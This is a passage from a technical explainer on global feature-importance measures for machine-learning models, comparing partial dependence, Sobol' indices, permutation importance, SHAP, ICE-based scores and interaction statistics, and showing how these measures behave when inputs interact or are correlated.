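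Until recently, the generalised terms had no explicit formula when the inputs were dependent. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) gives one for categorical inputs. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to continuous inputs by constructing building-block functions adapted to the distribution of the data, which turns finding the terms into a regression problem. In their experiments, the terms for single inputs and pairs often captured most of the variation in the model's output. But the theory assumes that the probability density of the inputs stays above some fixed positive minimum throughout a rectangular region. Strongly correlated inputs, such as height and weight, often violate this assumption because some combinations almost never occur.

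A third approach uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. We add the players one at a time, credit each with the gain they bring on joining, and average these credits over all possible orders. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) treats the inputs as players and the variance that a set of inputs explains as the gain. The resulting Shapley effects are never negative and add up to the total variance. In the table's example, each input gets half of the variance, whatever the correlation.

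The drawback is that an input can receive credit even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose the model is x₂, and x₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₂. Then x₁ explains 0.9² = 81 per cent of the variance if it is added first, and nothing more if it is added after x₂. Averaging the two gives x₁ about 40 per cent, although its PD curve is exactly flat.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, the best-known importance score in machine learning, comes from Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests. To compute it for one input, we measure the model's error on some data, shuffle that input's values among the rows, and measure the error again. The input's importance is the rise in error.

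For a linear model, we can work out what this rise should be. Let b be the coefficient of x, let e be the model's error for a row before shuffling, and let x′ be the value that the row receives from the shuffle. The new error is e + b(x − x′), and its square is

e² + 2be(x − x′) + b²(x − x′)²

The first part is the old squared error. The second averages zero if the model's errors are unrelated to x, as they are when the model is right. In the third, x and x′ are independent draws from the same distribution, so the average of (x − x′)² is twice the variance of x. Therefore

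permutation importance = 2 × b² × Var(x) = 2I²

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, prove the same for any additive model that matches the true relationship. The formula becomes 2 × Var(g(x)) instead of 2 × b² × Var(x), where g is the input's own curve. Their result doesn't require independent inputs. *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables* (2019) derives matching formulas for fitted additive and linear models. In all these cases, permutation importance ranks the inputs in the same order as the measure I.

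Correlation still affects both scores indirectly, through the coefficients. Gregorutti and colleagues consider two inputs that are equally correlated with the outcome and have correlation c with each other. Each gets a coefficient proportional to 1/(1 + c). At c = 0.9, the permutation importance of each input is 28 per cent of its value at c = 0, and I is 53 per cent of its value at c = 0. Each input still predicts the outcome just as well on its own, but the scores fall because their shared contribution is split between two coefficients.

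If the model has interactions, permutation importance no longer follows I. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove that for a model that predicts perfectly, with squared error and independent inputs, it equals twice the numerator of the total Sobol' index. That is easy to see from the product example. Shuffling x₁ gives an average squared change of 20, which is 2 × (9 + 1), while 2I² is only 18. (With dependent inputs, shuffling also creates unrealistic cases, a problem that it shares with partial dependence.)

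### Mean absolute SHAP values

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley value to a single prediction. The players are the inputs, and the gain is the change in the expected prediction when we learn an input's value. If a model predicts an above-average price for a house, SHAP values might attribute part of the difference to its living area and part to its neighbourhood. To score an input for the whole model, analysts usually average its absolute SHAP values over the data.

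In a linear model with independent inputs, learning x changes the expected prediction by b × (x − average of x), whichever inputs we already know. All orders give the same answer, so this is the SHAP value, and it equals the height of the centred PD curve at x. Averaging its absolute value gives

mean absolute SHAP = |b| × mean absolute deviation of x

The mean absolute deviation is the average distance from the mean, and it differs from the median absolute deviation, which Greenwell and colleagues suggest as a robust alternative. If the model has interactions, SHAP divides each ANOVA term equally among the inputs involved, as Ferrere and colleagues explain. In the product example, the case with output 12 lies 6 above the average. Its SHAP values are 3 + ½ = 3.5 for x₁ and 2 + ½ = 2.5 for x₂, where each ½ is half of the interaction term.

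The measure I uses the standard deviation of x, while SHAP uses its mean absolute deviation. The ratio of the mean absolute deviation to the standard deviation is 0.87 for a uniform input, 0.80 for a normal one and 0.74 for an exponential one. The two scores rank the inputs identically if all their distributions have the same shape, but can rank them differently otherwise, because the standard deviation squares the deviations and so gives rare large ones more weight.

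The loan example shows how far this can go. Two per cent of borrowers have defaulted before, which raises the prediction by 0.40, and half of them rent. Suppose now that renting raises the prediction by 0.10, that the effects simply add up, and that the inputs are independent. With I weighted by the data, the scores are:

| Input | I | Permutation importance | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
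| **Earlier default** | 0.056 | 0.0063 | 0.016 |
| **Renting** | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.050 |

Both I and permutation importance put the earlier default slightly ahead of renting, but renting is three times as important by mean absolute SHAP. Whether someone rents shifts everybody's prediction by 0.05 up or down from the average, while an earlier default shifts a few predictions by a lot and the rest by almost nothing. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether large errors or large effects on a few people matter out of proportion to their number, as they often do in lending.

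On Friedman's function, the formula gives 2.5 for x₄ and 1.25 for x₅, and Palar and colleagues report 2.503 and 1.256. For x₃, however, the average distance from the mean is 1.28, while they report 1.707. Measuring from the output at the centre of the range, x₃ = 0.5, gives 1.67, so they probably used the centre as their reference point. Herren and colleagues count the choice of reference distribution among the main difficulties in computing SHAP, and here the choice of reference changes the score for x₃ by about a third.

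In an engineering example from the same paper, I and mean absolute SHAP rank two inputs differently. The model is an emulator that Palar and colleagues built from 2,000 simulations, and it predicts a bending moment at the base of a wind turbine's tower from five wind and wave conditions. Wind direction is slightly more important than wave height by I, but only about half as important by mean absolute SHAP. The inputs have differently shaped distributions, and these two also interact strongly, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from each cause.

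### A model that has fitted noise

The measure I, Sobol' indices and mean absolute SHAP values require only the model and the inputs. Permutation importance also needs the observed outcomes because it measures error. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between measures of "sensitivity", which describe how the predictions vary, and measures of "risk", which describe how well the model performs.

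For a model that matches the true relationship, the difference hardly matters, which is why the formula above came out as 2I². But suppose that the true coefficient of x is β and the model has learned b instead, with everything else unchanged. Before shuffling, x contributes (β − b)² × Var(x) to the average squared error. After shuffling, the outcome still depends on the real x while the prediction depends on x′, so the contribution is (β² + b²) × Var(x). The difference is

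permutation importance = 2 × b × β × Var(x)

while I is still |b| times the standard deviation of x. If x has no real effect, β is zero and so is the permutation importance, however large b is. The model's predictions are already wrong about x, and shuffling makes them wrong in a different way but no worse on average. If b and β have opposite signs, the importance is negative, and shuffling improves the predictions.

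As an extreme case, suppose we fit a linear regression to 60 cases with 40 independent inputs, each with variance 1, and the outcome is pure noise, also with variance 1. The true coefficients are zero, but with so few cases the typical size of the fitted coefficients is about 0.23, which is also the typical I. On new cases, the variance of the predictions is about twice that of the outcome. The first-order Sobol' indices of the 40 inputs add up to 100 per cent, as they must for a linear model with independent inputs, and some inputs will look several times as important as others. On new data, however, the permutation importance of every input is zero, apart from chance variation.

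The new data are essential because the noise in the 60 cases used for the fit is correlated with the inputs. Shuffling an input in those cases therefore raises the error by about 2b² × Var(x), as if the effect were real. Breiman's original version avoids this by testing each tree of a random forest on the cases not used to grow it.

The PD standard deviation, I, is still useful for checking how a model treats people, because it can show effects that permutation importance misses. Suppose a lender's model has learned from a quirk of its training data to charge more to people with odd house numbers. The permutation importance of the house number on new data will be about zero, so an analyst who relies on it could easily overlook the input. Those people still pay more, though, and I shows that the model treats them differently. Permutation importance is much closer to what we need for deciding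 which data are worth collecting.

Scrambling an input doesn't quite measure how strongly predictive performance depends on having that input available, because the model stays fixed. A model fitted without the input might do nearly as well by using others in its place. Vannucci therefore proposes a separate index of this dependence, based on comparing models fitted to different sets of inputs. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) instead measures a model's reliance on an input by the ratio of the error after scrambling to the error before. It then finds the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a given type that predict about equally well. If the lowest value is close to 1, some good model hardly relies on the input, even if the model being studied relies on it heavily.

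## What does the measure miss when inputs interact?

The hand example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ had three rows, with x₂ equal to 2, 0 and 4, and its PD curve for x₁ rose from 2 to 6. Suppose the second row has an x₂ of −6 instead of 0. The first three lines of this table are the ICE curves, which trace each row's output as x₁ varies:

| | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 | x₁ = 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
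| **Row 1 (x₂ = 2)** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| **Row 2 (x₂ = −6)** | −6 | −12 | −18 | 6 |
| **Row 3 (x₂ = 4)** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| **Average** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slopes of the ICE curves are 2, −6 and 4, which average zero, so the PD curve is flat and I = 0, even though every prediction depends on x₁. Increasing x₁ from 1 to 3 raises the first row's output by 4 and the third's by 8, and lowers the second's by 12. The PD curve for x₂ has slope 2 because x₁ averages 2. If x₁ took the values −1, 0 and 1, both PD curves would be flat.

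Goldstein and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in data from a clinical trial. They modelled the symptoms of 156 patients with depression after 15 weeks of either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The inputs were the treatment and 37 facts about each patient. The PD curve for the treatment was flat, as if the choice made no difference, but the ICE curves crossed. Switching from therapy to the drug changed the predictions by between −3 and +3 points on a symptom scale, a spread of almost 20 per cent of the observed range. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

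A flexible model can also learn interactions from noise. To check for this, they fitted an additive model, in which the treatment has the same effect on everybody, and used it to generate artificial data. They refitted the flexible model to these data and drew its ICE plot, and repeated this until they had 19 such plots. The real plot was easy to pick out among the 20, whereas a viewer guessing at random would pick it only one time in 20.

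### A trivial input in first place

To show cancellation at its worst, Goldstein and his co-authors also made up a function:

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ × [x₃ ≥ 0]

The bracket equals 1 if x₃ is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The three inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Each extra unit of x₂ lowers y by 5 if x₃ is negative and raises it by 5 otherwise. The two cases are equally likely, so the PD curve of x₂ is exactly flat. The PD curve of x₃ is also flat, because x₃ only decides the sign of 5x₂, and x₂ averages zero. Only x₁ has a PD curve that isn't flat, and its term, 0.2x₁, accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the variance.

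When they fitted boosted trees to 1,000 noisy cases from this function, the PD curve for x₂ came out nearly flat, though a simple scatter plot of y against x₂ makes the connection obvious. Palar and colleagues later used the function, without any noise or fitted model, to compare sensitivity measures:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PD standard deviation, I** | 0.116 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| **First-order Sobol' index** | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
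| **Total Sobol' index** | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The trivial input x₁ scores more than ten times as high on I as either of the others, whose small scores are only sampling error. The first-order indices have the same problem because they come from the same flat curves. The total indices, which include interactions, attribute nearly all the variance to x₂ and x₃ together. Dropping the two inputs with the lowest values of I would therefore leave a model that explains almost nothing.

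Mean absolute SHAP values also rank x₂ and x₃ above x₁, but the reported figures (0.552 for x₁, 1.750 for x₂ and 0.750 for x₃) seem inconsistent with the definition of SHAP. SHAP splits the interaction equally, so x₂ and x₃ should get 1.25 each, and x₁ only 0.10.

### Measuring each curve before averaging

The PD standard deviation averages the ICE curves first and then measures how much the average varies. Palar and colleagues propose doing this in the opposite order:

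1. Compute the ICE curve of each row.
2. Take the standard deviation of each curve over the grid.
3. Take the mean of these standard deviations, written m from here on, and their standard deviation, written s.

A standard deviation is never negative, so a rising curve can't cancel a falling one. The rows of the first table have standard deviations of 2, 6 and 4, so m = 4 and s = 2, whereas I = 0.

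For Goldstein's function, we can work out both numbers exactly. Every ICE curve of x₂ is a straight line with slope 5 or −5, and its standard deviation is 5/√3, or 2.89, in either case. So m is 2.89 and s is 0. An ICE curve of x₃ is a step between −5x₂ and 5x₂, with a standard deviation of 5|x₂|. This varies evenly between 0 and 5 from row to row, so m is 2.5 and s is 5/√12, or 1.44. The reported values are very close:

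| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **m** | 0.116 | 2.908 | 2.505 |
| **s** | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.449 |

Now x₁ comes last by a wide margin. On Friedman's test function, by contrast, the change makes little difference, and the ranking of the inputs stays the same. For the three inputs without interactions, m equals I and s is zero. For x₁, which interacts with x₂, I is 2.176, m is 2.415 and s is 0.856. The gap between I and m is small because most of the ICE curves of x₁ broadly follow the average.

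Once you have the ICE curves, m and s take almost no further computation. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2022) mention in *vivid* that Greenwell's vip package already offers a score based on the variability of an input's ICE curves.

### How m and s relate to I and to the total Sobol' index

Two short calculations show that m and the total Sobol' index are closely connected, although Palar and colleagues stress that the two measure influence in fundamentally different ways. Both calculations assume that the inputs are independent and that each curve is weighted by how often each value of its input occurs.

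The first calculation shows that m is never smaller than I. Take two curves A and B over the same grid, and let r be the correlation between their heights. Then

Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 × r × SD(A) × SD(B)

Since r is at most 1, the right-hand side is at most (SD(A) + SD(B))², and therefore

SD(A + B) ≤ SD(A) + SD(B)

If we add further curves one at a time, the same holds for the sum of all n ICE curves. Dividing both sides by n gives

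I = SD of the average curve ≤ average of the curves' SDs = m

For a continuous distribution of the complement inputs C, this becomes

√Var(E[f(X, C) given X]) ≤ E[√Var(f(X, C) given C)]

which is a case of Minkowski's inequality. It requires only that the function is square-integrable, meaning that the average of its square is finite. Palar and colleagues prove the inequality for functions that are finite sums of products, each with one factor for the input under study and one for the complement inputs. This covers polynomials, including the kind of surrogate they use. They point out that their proof doesn't cover neural networks with several hidden layers, and leave the general case as a conjecture. Minkowski's inequality settles it, for neural networks and everything else with a finite variance.

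The second calculation connects m and s to the total index. The numerator of that index, as before, is the expected variance left once we know every input except x₁. The output can then vary only along one ICE curve, so the numerator is the mean variance of the ICE curves. If d is the standard deviation of a curve, its variance is d², and the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance:

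T₁ × Var(f) = E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d) = m² + s²

For x₃ in Goldstein's function, this gives 2.5² + 1.443² = 8.33. For x₂, it gives 2.887² + 0² = 8.33. Both equal the variance of the interaction between x₂ and x₃, as they should, because neither input has an effect on its own. For the function that multiplied a factor of 1 or 3 by a factor of 2 or 4, the ICE curves of x₁ go from 2 to 6 and from 4 to 12. Their standard deviations are 2 and 4, so m = 3 and s = 1, and m² + s² = 10, the same numerator as before.

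This explains why m ranks x₂ above x₃ in Goldstein's function while the total index ties them. Changing x₂ has an equally large effect in every row, while changing x₃ has a very large effect in some rows and hardly any in others. The total index squares the effects before averaging them, so the few very large ones make up for the small ones. Both rankings are valid, but m is the better choice for describing what an input does to a typical case.

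With the identity, an analyst who has kept the predictions behind a PD curve can compute the first-order index from I² and the total index from m² + s², without running the model again. This works only if the grid follows the data, which is also required for I² alone.

### Telling different kinds of interaction apart

The total index minus the first-order index is the share of the variance due to the input's interactions. Before dividing by the output's variance, the difference is

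m² + s² − I² = (m² − I²) + s²

Neither part can be negative, because m is at least as large as I. The first part, m² − I², is large when the ICE curves differ in shape or direction, so that they partly cancel when we average them. The second part, s², is large when the curves differ in how much they vary.

| Input | m² − I² | s² |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁ in the product of two positive factors** | 0 | 1 |
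| **x₁ in Friedman's function (from the reported values)** | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| **x₃ in Goldstein's function** | 6.25 | 2.08 |
| **x₂ in Goldstein's function** | 8.33 | 0 |

For Friedman's function, the two parts add up to 1.83, close to the exact interaction variance of 1.79.

We need both parts to rule out an interaction. Palar and colleagues warn that s can be zero for an input that interacts strongly, such as x₂ in Goldstein's function. They also write that there is no interaction when I equals m, but the first row of the table is a counterexample. If an interaction only stretches or shrinks a curve without turning it over, nothing cancels and I equals m, and their own proof includes this case.

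The measure m is much safer than I for deciding which inputs to drop from a model, because m is zero only if every ICE curve is flat, so that the input doesn't change the prediction for any row.

### A wind turbine and 510 wing profiles

An interaction that makes an effect stronger or weaker is usually less of a problem than one that reverses it. To detect reversals, Palar and colleagues compute the correlation between each ICE curve and the PD curve. A row with a correlation near 1 follows the average pattern, and a row with a correlation near −1 does the opposite. They then take the standard deviation of the correlations for each input.

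In their emulator of the bending moment at the base of a wind turbine's tower, I and m rank the three inputs that matter (wind speed, wind direction and wave height) in the same order. Wind speed has the largest effect, and its correlations hardly vary (a standard deviation of 0.058). Wind direction and wave height have a larger s than wind speed. They also interact more strongly than any other pair, with wave height mattering much more at some wind directions than at others.

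The standard deviations of the correlations are largest for wave period (0.444) and platform direction (0.573), but these inputs barely affect the output. A correlation doesn't depend on the size of a curve, so when all the curves are nearly flat, tiny wobbles can change its sign. The correlation is therefore informative only for inputs with a sizeable m.

The second engineering model predicts the drag on wing profiles from the angle of attack and eight coefficients that describe the shapes of the upper and lower surfaces. The data come from simulated air flows around 510 profiles at 13 angles, and the model explains 99.4 per cent of the variance in cases left out of the fitting. The angle of attack and three coefficients of the upper surface are the four most important inputs by every measure.

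I understates the influence of three of the four lower-surface coefficients. It is much smaller than m for these inputs because each one's positive and negative effects partly cancel. The PD curve of the first coefficient is almost flat because its effect on drag changes direction with the shape of the upper surface. Raising the fourth coefficient increases drag at positive angles of attack and reduces it at lower ones. The correlations for these two inputs have standard deviations of 0.705 and 0.829, compared with 0.011 for the angle of attack. An engineer who looked only at the PD curve of the fourth coefficient would not know which way to change it for a particular angle.

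In both models, then, I identified the leading inputs correctly, and the complete cancellation in Goldstein's function may be rare outside examples built to produce it. Partial cancellation evidently isn't. (Both analyses treat the inputs as independent, which is questionable for coefficients taken from real wing profiles.)

The correlation measure is undefined when the PD curve is exactly flat and mostly noise when the curve is nearly flat. Palar and colleagues therefore don't interpret it when I is below 0.5 per cent of m. This excludes x₂ and x₃ in Goldstein's function, where the reversals are most extreme. The measure also misses interactions that only stretch a curve, because all the correlations are then exactly 1.

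### Finding the pairs that interact

A large gap between the total and first-order indices shows that an input interacts with others, but not which ones. One way to find out is to colour the ICE curves by another input and look for a pattern, as Goldstein and his co-authors did with marital status. This takes a long time with dozens of inputs, so several researchers have proposed a score for each pair of inputs.

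Greenwell and colleagues build their interaction measure from the PD standard deviation. They compute the PD surface of the two inputs, hold the second input at one of its values, and take the standard deviation of the surface along the first. They repeat this for every value of the second input. If the inputs don't interact, all these standard deviations are equal, so their standard deviation measures the interaction. They then swap the roles of the inputs and average the two results.

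For x₂ and x₃ in Goldstein's function, the first half of the calculation gives 0, because the surface varies equally along x₂ whatever the value of x₃. The second half gives 1.44, so the score is 0.72. Both halves can be 0 even when the interaction is strong. Suppose two inputs each take the values −1 and 1 equally often, and the output is their product. The interaction accounts for all of the variance, because the output depends entirely on whether the signs match. But the surface varies equally along each input whatever the value of the other, so the score is 0. Like s, the score doesn't distinguish a rising curve from a falling one.

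An older score, the H-statistic, comes from Friedman and Popescu's *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). If two inputs don't interact, their PD surface is the sum of their PD curves, once all three are centred to average zero. The H-statistic measures the failure of this equation:

H² = Σ [PD₁₂(x₁, x₂) − PD₁(x₁) − PD₂(x₂)]² / Σ [PD₁₂(x₁, x₂)]²

Both sums run over the rows of the data. If the inputs are independent, the bracket in the numerator is the interaction term of the functional ANOVA, and so

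H² = V₁₂ / (V₁ + V₂ + V₁₂)

H² is 1 for the product of two signs and for x₂ and x₃ in Goldstein's function. For x₁ and x₂ in Friedman's function, it is 1.79/11.19, or 0.16.

Greenwell and colleagues compared their score with the H-statistic on boosted trees fitted to data from Friedman's function, in which only x₁ and x₂ interact. Their score ranked that pair first. To their surprise, the H-statistic ranked the pairs (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀) highest, although none of these four inputs affects the outcome.

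The likely reason is that the denominator of H² is small for irrelevant inputs. Suppose the model has fitted a little noise, so that x₈ and x₉ have partial variances of 0.005 each and their interaction has a variance of 0.01. Then H² is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, which is three times the value for x₁ and x₂, even though the variance of the interaction between x₁ and x₂ is 179 times as large. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, gives the same explanation for high values of H among irrelevant inputs.

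Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) tested this explanation in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*. They fitted a random forest to 1,000 cases from Friedman's function. The H-statistic was large for the real interaction, but also for many pairs of the five irrelevant inputs. When they left out the denominator and took the square root of the average squared bracket, most of the false interactions disappeared. This version is also in the units of the output, like I.

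Friedman and Popescu anticipated this difficulty. They advise computing H only for inputs that already matter to the model, and suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model's output when only influential interactions are of interest. The test in the 2018 paper shows what happens without these precautions, so it isn't a fair reason to reject the H-statistic altogether.

A more stubborn problem is that both scores depend on what the inputs do on their own. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, demonstrate this with simulated data. In a simplified version of their example, the output is b × x₁ + x₂ + x₁ × x₂, with independent inputs that are uniform between −1 and 1. Changing b changes the effect of x₁ on its own but leaves the interaction as it was. The exact values are:

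| | b = 1 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Variance of the interaction term** | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| **H²** | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| **Greenwell's score** | 0.33 | 0.25 |

H² rises because its denominator shrinks. Greenwell's score falls because, with b = 0.1, the slope along x₁ is negative for about half the values of x₂, and a standard deviation ignores the sign. Either score can therefore rank pairs of inputs in the wrong order. The H-statistic without its denominator doesn't have this problem when the inputs are independent, because it is then the standard deviation of the interaction term, and it seems the best of the three.

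Even that version needs checking against the PD surface. In a model of cervical cancer risk, Inglis and colleagues found a fairly strong interaction between a patient's number of sexual partners and number of sexually transmitted diseases. Neither input had much importance by itself, and they remark that an analyst might have wrongly discarded both. But the PD surface for the pair was flat, with no sign of an interaction. The mismatch may be partly because they computed the scores from only 30 randomly chosen patients to save time.

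Nobody has established how large H must be to count as a strong interaction. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) adds that H can exceed 1 and is unstable when computed on a sample of the rows. To judge whether a value of H could be due to chance, Friedman and Popescu fit a model without interactions, create artificial outcomes from its predictions and shuffled errors, refit the full model to these outcomes, and recompute H. Repeating this many times shows how large H tends to be when the inputs don't interact, but refitting a large model that often may be impractical.

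### Splitting the data into regions

A score for a pair of inputs doesn't show how one changes the effect of the other. Another approach is to divide the data into groups whose ICE curves have similar shapes and draw a PD curve for each group.

Herbinger and colleagues' method, REPID, finds the groups with a decision tree. It first centres each ICE curve by subtracting the curve's average. It then tries every possible split on every complement input, such as "x₂ is at most 0", and keeps the one with the smallest total squared distance between the curves and their group's average curve. It repeats this within each group until further splits bring little improvement.

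In the first table of this section, the squared distances of the centred curves from their flat average add up to 112. If we split the rows by the sign of x₂, the first and third rows form one group, with an average slope of 3, and the second row forms the other, with a slope of −6. The squared distances from each group's own average add up to 4. The overall PD curve described none of the three rows, but two regional curves, one rising and one falling, describe them well.

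REPID reduces the mean squared distance between the centred ICE curves and their average. Before any split, this equals the interaction variance discussed earlier, m² + s² − I², when the curves are weighted as they are in the grid. The percentage by which a split reduces it therefore shows how much of the interaction involves the input used for the split.

We can test this on one of Herbinger and colleagues' simulated examples, in which the slope of the output along x₂ is −8, plus 8 if x₁ is positive, plus 16 if x₃ is zero. Each condition holds half the time, so the slope is −8, 0, 8 or 16, equally often. The overall PD curve has a slope of 4, which matches none of these. The condition on x₃ contributes 64 to the variance of the slope and the condition on x₁ contributes 16, so x₃ should account for 80 per cent of the interaction and x₁ for 20 per cent. With a random forest fitted to 500 cases,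 REPID attributed 83.5 per cent to x₃ and 14 per cent to x₁. It used no other inputs, and its four regional curves removed 97.5 per cent of the interaction variance.

They also applied REPID to a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, using data on 891 passengers. The overall PD curve for age falls until about 20 and is then flat. The regional curves differ considerably, mainly by sex, class and fare. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival drops steeply between infancy and the twenties. For women in the upper and middle classes, or with expensive tickets, it is high at every age. The splits removed 64 per cent of the interaction variance, so 36 per cent remains within the groups.

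REPID makes a separate set of regions for each input under study, so studying ten inputs may require keeping track of ten different ways of dividing the data. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method called GADGET, which looks for a single set of regions that makes the curves of several inputs more uniform at once. It works with SHAP values and accumulated local effects as well as with partial dependence. In one example, a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has different effects on working days and days off, and the overall curve blends the two.

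With either method, the user has to decide when to stop splitting. A shallow tree gives a few curves that are easy to compare but may catch only the strongest interactions. Splitting further finds weaker ones too, but it produces more curves to read, each based on fewer cases.

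## What goes wrong when inputs are correlated?

Suppose a model predicts a health outcome from several inputs, including sex and pregnancy. To find the height of the PD curve at "pregnant", we set the pregnancy column to "pregnant" in every row and average the predictions, about half of which are then for pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch (2019) use a similar example in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* to explain why they distrust all methods that change one column and leave the rest alone.

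Evaluating a model at combinations of inputs unlike any in its training data is called *extrapolation*. Pfister and Bühlmann (2026), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, describe it as straightforward for parametric models, which fix the form of the equation in advance, and difficult for nonparametric ones, such as tree ensembles, whose shape comes from the data. Grömping points out that an altered row can be a sensible combination of inputs and still be missing from the training data. She considers this a more important problem than absurd combinations, because the model will return a prediction there without warning.

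Extrapolations can easily make up most of the predictions averaged at a point on the PD curve. In one of Apley's examples, two inputs run from 0 to 1, and the data are scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁. When x₁ is 0.3, x₂ is nearly always between about 0.16 and 0.44. But the PD curve at 0.3 averages predictions over the x₂ values of all the rows, and about 70 per cent of those values lie outside that range.

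### Three models that agree on every row

Take the extreme case in which two inputs are equal in every row, like the readings of two identical thermometers. The rows are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the outcomes are 1, 2 and 3. At least three formulas fit perfectly:

| Model | Outputs for the three rows | PD curve of x₁ at 1, 2, 3 | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| **x₂** | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
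| **2x₁ − x₂** | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4 | 2 |

The standard deviation of x₁ is 1, so the PD standard deviation is 1, 0 or 2, depending on the formula. The formula a × x₁ + (1 − a) × x₂ fits these rows for any number a, and its PD standard deviation for x₁ is |a|, which can be anything from zero upwards. Each score is correct for its own formula, but the data don't determine which formula we get, so they don't determine the score either. A test set doesn't help, because the inputs are equal there too. The fitting method determines the formula, as it did with the lasso and the two nearly identical inputs.

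Real inputs are rarely exactly equal, but the problem fades slowly as the correlation weakens. Suppose x₂ has a standard deviation of 1, x₁ differs from it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the outcome contains noise with a standard deviation of 1. If we estimate a by least squares from 100 rows, the estimate has a standard error of 1 / (√100 × 0.1) = 1. If a is really 1, the estimate could easily be 0 or 2. We would need 10,000 rows to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

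Grömping found the same problem with random forests. She simulated 2,000 cases from her formula 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂, with a correlation of −0.9 between the inputs, and fitted two forests that differed in one setting, the number of inputs considered at each split. Both explained 95.3 per cent of the variance. But over the whole rectangle of input values, including the corners with no data, the typical error was about 18 for one forest and 12 for the other, compared with 0.2 for a linear model with the right terms. A user could not have told from the accuracy figures that the forests differed from each other or that both were badly wrong in the corners.

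### How forests and neural networks extrapolate

Hooker and Mentch wanted to know what flexible models do in such places, so they simulated data from a formula simple enough to give the right answers:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

All ten inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The inputs are independent except for x₁ and x₂, whose correlation can be adjusted. Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 cases, fitted a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units, and a linear model, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance. They repeated this 50 times. The first five inputs have equal coefficients and equal spread, so they should tie in importance whatever the correlation.

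With independent inputs, all three models ranked the inputs correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear model still did so, but the forests and the neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and frequently above x₉, whose coefficient is 20 per cent larger. In a variant, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, which should give them an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. At high correlations, their average rank fell towards 4 as the data grew, but it never dropped below 5, even with 5,000 cases.

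These scores come from permutation importance, which for a linear model equals 2I². Hooker and Mentch also looked at PD curves and found that the forest's curve for x₁ was less flattened at its ends when x₁ and x₂ were correlated. This makes x₁ look stronger than an independent input with the same coefficient. The neural networks' curves varied more from one simulation to the next.

A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, x₂ has no effect, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. No cases have a high x₁ and a low x₂. Each leaf of a tree covers a rectangle, and a rectangle that covers this empty corner must extend along one edge until it includes some data. In some trees those cases are low on both inputs, so the prediction is low, and in others they are high on both, so the prediction is high. The forest averages the trees and predicts something in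 between. Its output in the corner therefore depends on x₂, and the PD curve of x₂, which should be flat, rises.

Neural networks fail differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data from this formula, the networks' predictions differed more the farther the inputs were from the data. The average over many networks may be reasonable, but a user normally has only one.

Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-input test with other software and found less distortion. The forests again exaggerated the importance of x₁ and x₂, but with the neural networks, which explained about 99 per cent of the variance, both inputs had about the same importance as in the independent case. So the distortion in neural networks seems to depend on how they are trained.

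Models with a fixed formula can also go wrong when inputs are correlated. For the Boston housing data, Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs. It was the most accurate of their three models on test data, with an R² of about 0.92. Yet the permutation importance of one input, the share of land zoned for large lots, was about 220, although the variance of the home values is only 84. When they allowed only realistic changes to that input, its importance fell to 0.72. In one district, homes were worth $8,800 and the model predicted $6,000, but it predicted roughly minus one million dollars for at least one of the altered rows used to compute SHAP values. PD curves use the same kind of altered rows. Their random forest was much less affected, presumably because a forest averages observed outcomes and can't predict anything outside their range.

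### Remedies that change the question

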